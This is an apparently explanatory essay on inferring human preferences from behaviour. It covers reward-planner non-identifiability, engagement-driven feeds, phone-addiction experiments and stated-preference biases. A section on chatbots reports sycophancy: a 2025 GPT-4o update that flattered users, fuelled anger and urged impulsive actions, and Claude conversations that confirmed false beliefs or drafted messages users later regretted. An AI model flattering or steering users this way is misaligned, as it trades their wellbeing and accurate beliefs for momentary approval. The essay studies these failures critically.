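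A similar argument applies to the reversed reward function. In the believable pair, Mara values practice and gives in when tired. A second pair reverses the sign of her rewards and has the planner reverse it back before doing anything else. In this pair, Mara hates practising, and her only good decisions are the ones she makes when tired. Describing this pair takes little more than two extra minus signs, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what she wants from its exact opposite.

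All this depends on the programming language. The complexities that any two languages assign differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the believable pair is the single character "0" and every rival takes billions of characters. Applying Occam's razor would then give the right answer, but only because the designer had built it into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring that the conversions described above, including the double reversal, never lengthen a program by more than a constant c. They call a language that meets this condition *c-reasonable*, and rely on intuition to judge how small c should be. Researchers have not agreed on a general definition of a reasonable language.

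Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't remove the problem either. Penalising running time, for example, makes no difference to the planner that ignores rewards. It would count against the greedy pair, which is short but slow because its planner has to consult Mara's rule once for every available action, but not if planners can read the program that computes the rewards. A planner can then recognise that the program only restates her rule, and run the rule once.

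Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a hybrid can still meet the requirement. For example, Mara could ignore rewards when she is tired and be greedy when she is rested.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy. They also prove that, in a c-reasonable language, the degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest pair in complexity, and the reversed pair is within c of the original. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the believable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones.

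The conjecture matters because the proofs do not rule out that the believable pair is the simplest of all. If it were, the degenerate pairs could be only slightly more complex and still be far less likely. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely.

The main argument for the conjecture is that a believable pair contains a lot of information about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A planner that includes anchoring must also specify how strong the effect is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. One could calculate the person's regret in every situation from a believable pair. This calculation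 is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the regret is always zero or, for the anti-greedy planner, always the same amount.

Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, makes a similar point with someone bidding for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation. She prefers either milk or dark, and she may also have a bias that makes her bid high on the kind she likes less. That gives four combinations of preference and bias but only two patterns of bidding, so we can't tell from her bids which combination is hers.

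This shows that preferences and biases together can contain more information than behaviour does, but not that the extra information takes a long program to write down. If some short program could calculate from Mara's behaviour how large her mistake was each evening, the conjecture would be false. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that philosophers and economists have looked for such a procedure for a very long time without success, which they call indicative but not a proof.

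They also point out that people's judgements of rationality vary. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. If so, which pair seems believable depends partly on who is judging, and that information isn't in Mara's behaviour. I find this the most convincing of their arguments, though it also makes me wonder whether there is a single right pair to find.

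*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes the premise that human values are irreducibly complex, because many of them follow from a few others. Someone who values a flu vaccination probably does so because she values not having flu, and an observer who knows she wants to avoid flu can work out the value of the vaccination from its expected consequences. Mara's assistant could similarly derive the value of an evening's practice from how much she wants to play well. This may make the reward function much shorter, but not the list of her biases. It also requires an assumption about how she thinks, which is that she values things in proportion to their expected consequences.

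A similar problem arises in physics, where one could put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and have laws of nature that do nothing. This does not make physics impossible, because physicists can usually test rival laws by making something new happen. But no experiment on Mara's behaviour could favour one compatible pair over another, because the assistant already knows what she would do in every situation.

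### Looking inside the head

Two planners that produce the same behaviour could work differently inside, so neuroscience might seem able to tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls instead of folding. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice may want the money and have calculated that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but she calls in either case.

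If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when it was likely to win or likely to lose. But this works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability. Patterns of brain activity have no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to decide what each one represented. In practice, people would also watch what Alice did when she knew Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting this already takes many assumptions about her.

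### Christiano's easy problem

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a related conclusion without a theorem. In what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*, a learner with unlimited computing power has a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem far from solved.

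Machine-learning researchers usually judge a model by how accurately it predicts, but Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of Mara would only let the assistant do what she would have done. To do better than she does, the assistant needs a model of her mistakes that specifies which parts of her behaviour to discard. We can't choose this model by its predictive accuracy, because the table already contains every prediction. Christiano concludes that the error model is "the main affair", whereas existing methods mostly treat errors as random noise added to good decisions.

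He accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, such as driving, where people behave more or less rationally. He doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also doesn't expect cognitive science to settle the matter. A scientist asked what the human brain optimises might well answer "reproductive success", which isn't the kind of answer people were looking for, and researchers may instead find that the question was badly defined.

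Asking Mara wouldn't solve the problem, because speaking is also behaviour and Christiano's table already includes her answers. When she says she wants to practise every evening, the assistant must assume something about whether she is sincere and knows her own mind to use the statement as evidence about her rewards. That assumption may be very reasonable, but it doesn't come from her behaviour.

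### What people assume about one another

People constantly tell others' mistakes from their preferences, and they often agree. A friend who watched Alice walk into the Donut Store in the experiments by Evans and colleagues might say that she had given in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people agree, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation alone. These *normative assumptions* concern what counts as a mistake or which reward functions are plausible. One example is that a choice someone makes when tired, against a plan she made when rested, is probably a mistake. With that assumption, the assistant would infer that Mara values practice on tired evenings. If it assumed instead that tired people know when they need to rest, it would infer the opposite from the same record.

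The methods in the previous section succeeded because they included assumptions of this sort. Shah and colleagues, for example, either told their network some of the true rewards or started it close to optimal planning. By contrast, as Skalse and Abate point out, Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns a learner that has to infer the rewards and the planner together from a single stream of data, guided only by a preference for overall simplicity. The theorem therefore does not imply that value learning is impossible, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will make it possible.

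Assumptions that people share can still be wrong. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, an essay that builds on the Occam's razor paper, distinguishes attributing preferences to someone to predict what she will do from attributing them to satisfy those preferences. It argues that only the second is the assistant's job, so her friends' ability to predict Mara's evenings is weak evidence that they know what would be good for her.

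Evidence also suggests that people overestimate how rational others are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, drew on an earlier experiment in which participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Choosing one sweet over two others, for example, suggests a strong liking for it. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes noisily rational choice. In a separate dataset of nearly 10,000 choices between gambles, people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with picking the higher expected payoff. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ, but the gap is large.

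### Whether language models have absorbed these assumptions

Language models learn from text in which people explain, excuse and criticise one another's behaviour, so they may have picked up human normative assumptions without anyone specifying them. This would not contradict the theorem, because the assumptions would come from the text.

In spring 2024, Liu and colleagues gave five models the same 47 choices to compare in pairs. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. In a harder version with electric shocks instead of sweets, where choosing one shock over two reveals little about the chooser's tastes, the correlation was 0.87. GPT-4o's correlation with the best rational model was only 0.74, so where people's rankings differed from the rational model's, GPT-4o's tended to be closer to people's. Without step-by-step reasoning, its correlation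 with people's rankings fell to 0.65 for sweets and 0.51 for shocks.

Like people, GPT-4o also overestimated how rational people are. When it was asked to predict the choices between gambles, again reasoning step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the higher expected payoff and only 0.61 with what people chose. Its predictions were closer to the human choices when the researchers asked it what monkeys would choose.

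These results suggest that the models had learned much about how people interpret choices. But the ranking task didn't involve temptation, habit or broken plans, so it couldn't test whether models distinguish mistakes from preferences the way people do. The models are also more than two years old.

More recent evidence is indirect. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran economic and financial experiments, originally designed to reveal human biases, on several families of language models. As the models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more human-like in tasks about preferences, while the advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from a system that treated false beliefs as errors and unusual tastes as legitimate, although the experiments tested the models' own answers and not their judgements of other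 people. Horter and colleagues came closer to the question by using a language model as a judge, but they tested it only where there was no doubt about what counted as the mistake.

How much such models help depends on how many assumptions are still missing. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which people need to label only a few examples of biases and preferences, and a pessimistic one in which they need to label many more. A language model that already shared most human assumptions would make the optimistic scenario more likely, but it might still be wrong about Mara. If it was trained on many stories of people abandoning good resolutions to stay on the sofa, it could reasonably guess that all her video evenings are lapses, though after thinking it over she wants to keep at least two evenings in ten idle.

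## Choices that people regret: feeds and chatbots trained on approval

Many people regret the time they spend on social media and video platforms, and some regret following a chatbot's advice. Yet designers of feeds and chatbots often assume that people do what they want, instead of trying to tell mistakes from preferences. Online platforms rank posts and videos by likes, comments and playing time, and companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings of the answers. On this assumption, Mara's six video evenings mean that she wants videos, so a video app would look for ones that keep her watching longer.

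### The bowl of chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and a host who has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may hope someone will move the bowl, even while reaching for another handful. The host could safely refill a bowl of salad. But a host who assumes that guests want whatever they eat can make things worse for them while trying to please them.

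In this model, the platform aims only to make its users happy, but it still goes wrong because it observes only their behaviour. The failure therefore doesn't depend on the profit motive, which people often blame for what feeds do to their users.

A user of the platform sees one item after another, and two decision-makers share control of her. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, she moves on to the next one automatically. If not, system 2, which looks ahead, decides whether she stays. System 2 also decides whether she opens the app in the first place. Four quantities determine what happens:

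- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the *span* of the content, the probability after each item that system 2 wants another.
- p is its *moreishness*, the probability that an item appeals to system 1 and carries her on to the next.

A session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, she consumes 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. Then system 2 has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to tempt system 1. That takes another p ÷ (1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the phases together gives

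expected session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

expected benefit = (v̄ − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 keeps her off the platform and both figures are zero. Suppose Mara's video app starts with v̄ = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, and then changes its content.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to Mara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
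| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds hold her for ten items. One gives her twice the original benefit and the other gives her none, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it could change only p, it would see sessions lengthen steadily until she suddenly stopped coming, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to an addict going "cold turkey". They prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero.

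Moreishness isn't always bad, because items that tempt people may also be more enjoyable. If v̄ rises with p in the example, so that v̄ = 2 + p, the benefit climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55 and then falls to zero at about p = 0.9, while the average session grows from 5 items to 6.2 and then to 14.5. Longer sessions therefore accompany a rising benefit until p reaches about 0.55, and a falling one after that.

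To use engagement safely, a platform would therefore have to know how changing its content affects value, span and moreishness together. It can't learn this from behaviour within a session, and neither could a browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed purely for the user's sake. Kleinberg and colleagues think that a platform could learn more about its content by combining a model of people's inner conflicts with even a small amount of other data, and then decide how heavily to rely on engagement for each kind of content. How heavily to rely on it may also differ between people, since only some guests can't stop eating nuts.

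Such data could come from how often people open the app, since in the model System 2 alone makes that decision. A user who seldom opens it but stays for hours when she does is probably not happy with it. This inference relies on the model's assumption that she foresees how her sessions will go. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay could keep returning to a feed that leaves her worse off.

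### How far ahead a user has to look

Mara could try to teach the app what she wants by refusing its most tempting videos. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates when this would benefit her. In the model, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation and system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement. It starts with an uncertain estimate of what type of user she is and revises it each time she accepts or refuses a recommendation. In the case Shirali analyses most closely, everyone spends longer on one kind of content, but some users get more out of the other kind.

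Suppose tempting videos hold Mara's attention for 40 minutes and piano lessons for 10, but she gets a reward of 8 from the videos and 10 from the lessons. If she accepts every recommendation, an algorithm that maximizes her viewing time will offer only the videos. To change that, she has to turn down more than three quarters of them, so that they average less than 10 minutes per offer. She gives up some enjoyment each time she refuses, because she does like the videos.

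If users like her are common enough, the app offers lessons from the start, since it expects them to refuse anything else. Otherwise she has to compare two plans. She can accept the videos and get 8 every time, or refuse once, get nothing now and receive 10 at every later step. If she multiplies the value of each further step by γ, refusing is better when γ is above 8 ÷ 10. Shirali expresses this as a minimum horizon, where the horizon is 1 ÷ (1 − γ):

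minimum horizon = reward from lessons ÷ (reward from lessons − reward from videos)

For Mara, this is 10 ÷ (10 − 8), or 5 interactions. If the videos were worth 9 to her, it would be 10 interactions, and if they were worth 5, it would be 2. A user who looks less far ahead accepts the tempting content every time and loses reward at each interaction, whereas a user who looks further ahead loses a fixed amount once. So the people most prone to short-sighted choices are the least able to correct an algorithm that learns from their choices.

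Shirali then adds a button that takes a little effort to click and gives the user no direct reward. Clicking it signals to the algorithm that she doesn't want this kind of content, so she no longer has to rely only on refusing to watch it. She can watch up to a quarter of the tempting videos and still get the signal across. If a click lowers her payoff by 0.5, the minimum horizon falls from 5 interactions to 4.25.

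That is a modest reduction, and its size depends on how tempting the videos are. If lessons held her for 30 minutes instead of 10, the horizon would fall to 2.25. The formula helps least when tempting content holds people many times longer than the content they prefer, which seems to be when they need help most.

These results assume that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves. The same person can also be a different type in different sessions. In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but may want to hear a favourite, distracting singer later in the day. If an app learned that Mara wants lessons from evenings when she was rested, it could be wrong about what she wants when she is tired.

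### A field experiment on phone use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studied how much of people's screen time goes against their own plans. It recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Each participant installed an app, Phone Dashboard, that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, web browsers and YouTube. The study ran in 2020, with four surveys three weeks apart and six more weeks of recording.

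The team randomised two treatments independently. One group received a bonus of $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less. The team takes this persistence as evidence of habit formation, meaning that use today increases demand for use later.

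The other treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user couldn't immediately override it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that constrained their use and still had them in the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. A person without self-control problems would have little reason to pay for something that only removes options.

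The main estimate is that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. It comes from a model fitted to the experiment, not from the experiment alone. The estimate is based on the assumption that the limits removed self-control problems entirely, which is cautious because any that remained would make the true effect larger. The model also projects how the initial 22-minute reduction would grow in the long run as people's habits weakened, and this projection depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade.

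The participants had also chosen to join, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal. Offering the feature without that guidance would probably have had a smaller effect. Reweighting the sample to resemble the national population, however, raises the modelled share.

People vary widely around the 48-minute average. In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. It would therefore be a poor guess for an assistant to assume that Mara was average.

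The brief also distinguishes addictive features from merely engaging ones by what people would choose in advance. An engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time in future, and an addictive one makes them want to restrict it. Both increase use, so usage data can't separate them, but the limits people set for tomorrow might. Overuse doesn't show that a product is bad for someone overall, because, according to the brief, people can use something more than they would like and still get a lot out of it. The brief estimates the loss from self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks.

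### The chatbot that users liked in tests

Shirali's model also applies to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that keeps affirming what its user says may hold longer conversations while delaying progress. Unlike viewing time, a thumbs-up is a stated preference, but like an impulsive choice, it reflects how things seem to the user at that moment.

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it aimed to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

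OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often informative because it usually means something has gone wrong. But users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the thumbs data was probably only part of the cause.

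The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

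The company finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

This is a company's early account of its own error, and it doesn't report how many users came to regret anything. The users who approved of the model in the test may have continued to approve of it. The episode does show that a test based on immediate approval could not catch a fault that training on immediate approval had helped to produce. OpenAI said it would block future releases over such behaviour even when user tests looked good.

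### High ratings and later regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of both approval and regret in conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where the two lead authors work. Their main sample was 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Language models screened and classified the conversations, so no researcher read users' messages.

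The study defines *disempowerment* as holding inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's delusion, call their partner "toxic", or write every message they send in a courtship.

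Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

The team studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The comparison is limited because people choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. But if users had noticed and disliked what was happening, their ratings should have been lower.

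Some conversations also contained signs that harm had occurred. In one group of around 50 instances, users had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached them on. Many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another group of about 50, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs and had often acted on them, losing money or relationships. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

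The ratings showed the same split. Interactions in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs scored above average, while those in which users had acted against their values scored well below average.

The second result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify such actions. Someone who sent a drafted message and was happy with it would not have counted, so the study doesn't show what proportion of people regret sending such messages. It also missed anyone who regretted a message later but never told the chatbot, so the researchers consider their figures a likely lower bound.

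Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model, a reward model of the kind used to train chatbots, would encourage this behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best. The model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its choices were disempowering about as often as replies picked without it. Training on more than raw approval seems to have removed most of the model's preference for disempowering replies, but it did not make the model reliably reject them.

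### Whether regret deserves the last word

Regret is also a judgement that someone makes at one moment, and the regret may be mistaken rather than the choice. Mara may wish on Thursday morning that she had practised on Wednesday night, but by then she has slept and no longer feels how tired she was. Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that system 2's preferences are the person's "actual" ones. Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner can't avoid normative assumptions of this kind.

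A computer model can define regret as the amount by which a choice falls short of the best alternative. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulate an assistant that suggests an outing to a traveller only if it expects this shortfall to be small. They can check the assistant's predictions because they wrote the simulated travellers' preferences themselves. A real person's regret, by contrast, is a feeling about an alternative that she never experienced.

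The Claude study shows how people can regret a sound choice or fail to regret a mistaken one. Many of the messages that users regretted had led to rejection, blocking or a damaged relationship. People tend to regret whatever turns out badly, including messages they wrote themselves, and a drafted message that won someone over would probably have caused no regret, even if it sounded little like the sender. The users who had lost money or relationships over a conspiracy theory mostly felt no regret.

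A person's longer view may still deserve some extra weight, because a judgement that takes in more of the relevant facts is usually better. In the model of the chips, system 2 considers the whole session, including what system 1 will do, while system 1 considers only the next item. This argument fails where the later view leaves something out, as Mara's morning view leaves out her tiredness.

The phone experiment offers better evidence than a single moment of regret, because participants could revise their limits every day for the following day, and most kept them for weeks. Those repeated choices make it less likely that the limits reflected a passing mood, but they don't rule out an error that people make every time they plan ahead, such as underestimating how much they will want to relax. Participants reported better concentration and less distraction when the bonus reduced their use.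 Measures of happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression showed no significant change, so the experiment doesn't settle whether participants judged better when planning ahead than in the moment.

People can regret their restrictions too. Allcott and colleagues note in their brief that a limit that users can't relax may lock them into a choice they come to regret, while one that is too easy to relax does little. Some versions of their app made people wait two, five or twenty minutes before extending a limit. If temptation fades quickly, someone who still wants more after a short wait is probably not just giving in to it. Such a delay gives the assistant a third judgement from Mara, made close enough to the evening that she knows how tired she is.

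An assistant can treat regret, like choices, as evidence with its own pattern of error. On reflection, Mara would give up two to four of her six video evenings, so suppose that three of the six are mistakes. Suppose also that she expresses regret after 80% of the mistaken evenings and, because rest looks unnecessary in the morning, after 40% of the evenings she would want to keep. Her regret then raises the probability that an evening was a mistake from 50% to 67%, and its absence lowers it to 25%. If the assistant blocked videos on every evening of the kind she regretted, she would have wanted to keep a third of those evenings.

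## What people say they want, and how far it can be trusted

Regret comes too late to change the evening that caused it, so the assistant might do better to ask Mara beforehand what she wants. Her answer can cover options she has never faced. Before anyone installs software that corrects her recordings, she can say she doesn't want it. She can also say that she watches these videos but doesn't want more of them, which the assistant couldn't learn from the videos she picks.

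### Why a system has to ask

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) argues that feeds go wrong because clicks, likes and viewing time are a poor guide to what Frankfurt calls second-order desires, which are people's desires about what to want. Brown thinks a feed built on these signals will therefore tend to pull people away from what they endorse.

Brown's main example is a user who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. She may have enjoyed it and want more like it. It may have caught her eye even though she has no preference between the two kinds of video, or even though she thinks it's a waste of time and would rather see the kind she skipped. She may think both are a waste of time and want something else. She may have hated it but kept watching, or her spouse may have started talking to her. A system that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish these cases.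 Brown credits the underlying point to Amartya Sen's work in the 1970s, and concludes that a recommender meant to serve the desires people endorse could hardly avoid asking about them.

This is convincing for a twelve-second view, but too strong for behaviour in general. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people who set limits on their own phone use revealed something close to a meta-preference without stating it. But someone had to build those limits and offer them, which takes much more work than asking a question.

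Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people's answers too, because an answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. But survey researchers and psychologists have spent decades measuring how answers go wrong, so the assistant can base its assumptions about Mara's answers on evidence.

### Answers that cost nothing

*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would pay for something and what they pay when the money is real. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that measured both and found that the hypothetical amounts were on average 21% higher than the real ones.

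The gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay may be larger for goods that nobody sells, such as the protection of a forest. Economists have often estimated that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two or three. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), which covers 28 studies of various goods, found a median ratio of stated to actual value of only 1.35, though a few of the ratios were very large.

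A constant overstatement would do little harm, because the assistant could divide by 1.21 and the order of Mara's preferences would stay the same. But the bias also depends on how researchers ask. According to the Marketing Center's *Quick but not dirty*, a notice about the same meta-analysis, indirect methods, such as having people choose among products at different prices, overstate real payments by 10 percentage points more than asking for an amount does. Marketing researchers had widely assumed that indirect methods were more accurate, but hypothetical choices are still only statements about what people would buy.

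### Questions that move the answer

People's answers can be unstable even when real money is at stake. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they stated the most they would pay for it, knowing they might really have to buy it. Students whose digits were above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the average offer was $56 among the fifth of students with the highest digits and $16 among the fifth with the lowest. This effect, in which an irrelevant number shifts people's answers, is called *anchoring*.

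The students were more consistent in how they ranked the products. Nearly all offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, whatever their digits. An assistant could therefore put more trust in which of two things a person says she prefers than in how much she says she values either. The size of the anchoring effect is uncertain, since Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak anchoring in similar experiments.

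The order of questions also affects people's answers. In 1948, American pollsters asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters from abroad come in and send back the news as they saw it. About 37% of people agreed when this question came first, compared with 73% when the pollsters had just asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is that the earlier question made people think about treating both sides fairly. If so, the second figure may be the better guide to what they thought, because they had considered more before answering. An assistant therefore can't just look for a neutral order and treat every other answer as distorted.

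People also give answers that make them look good. Leggett and colleagues (2003) asked visitors to Fort Sumter, a national monument in South Carolina, what they would pay for their visit. Those who answered an interviewer face to face gave amounts 23% to 29% higher than those who filled in the form themselves. Mara may also like to sound like someone who practises, even though her assistant isn't a stranger interviewing her.

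### Preferences that the question creates

Many psychologists doubt that people always have a true answer that these errors distort and a better question would bring out. They think people often *construct* a preference when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind.

The best-known evidence comes from gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
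- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Many people chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one when they valued each separately. In one such pair, the bets had almost the same expected value, $3.95 and $3.94. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. A common explanation is that choosing directs attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price directs it to the amount. If that is right, it makes little sense to ask which bet people preferred before they were asked either question.

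Blair, Larson and Law (2025) apply this view to AI in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. They argue that people asked to judge an AI agent in an unfamiliar setting are partly working out what they want as they answer, and they use a guided dialogue to help people do this. The view is less plausible for familiar things, because someone who has hated coriander for thirty years already has that preference before a waiter asks about it.

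Brown accepts that some preferences are constructed, but he doesn't think this makes them arbitrary. In his example, a lawyer first realises that she wants to be a painter when a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself in law. Whether the new wish is a good one for her still depends on facts about her, such as which surroundings suit her and what kinds of challenge she enjoys.

He also raises a difficulty for his own proposal. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual partly because Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. If those services had shown her only what she asked for, she would probably not have seen these recommendations.

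### A feed ranked by what users said

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested what would happen if a feed showed people what they say they want. They recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

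Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24 each). It also made readers feel worse about those opponents. Twitter's experiments found that this ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. Yet participants wanted its tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18).

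The team then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed satisfies stated preferences better by construction. It also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness, and it was less partisan and hostile.

But the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile mainly because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the new feed and the engagement feed.

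This looks more like people getting what they asked for than like a measurement error. Earlier work on Facebook found that ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. Milli and colleagues suggest that a preference for one's own political side may be more deliberate than a preference for one's own racial or religious group. If so, asking people to reflect for longer wouldn't necessarily remove it.

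They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, which is an important limit on their result. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. In another version, the team broke ties between tweets with equal scores by favouring the less hostile one instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced the hostile content without showing people more of their own side. With only three possible answers, many tweets tie, so a designer can pursue a second aim without overruling anything a user said.

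### Steering a feed in words

Users of some large platforms can now say what they want in their feeds. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. The system infers a person's interests from their behaviour and lists them in plain language, and the person can add or remove items.

In one review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 listed interests as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected content they had viewed without being interested in it, and another 29% had been only passing interests. The first group made up roughly one in twenty of all the interests shown, so the gap Brown describes was real here but not enormous.

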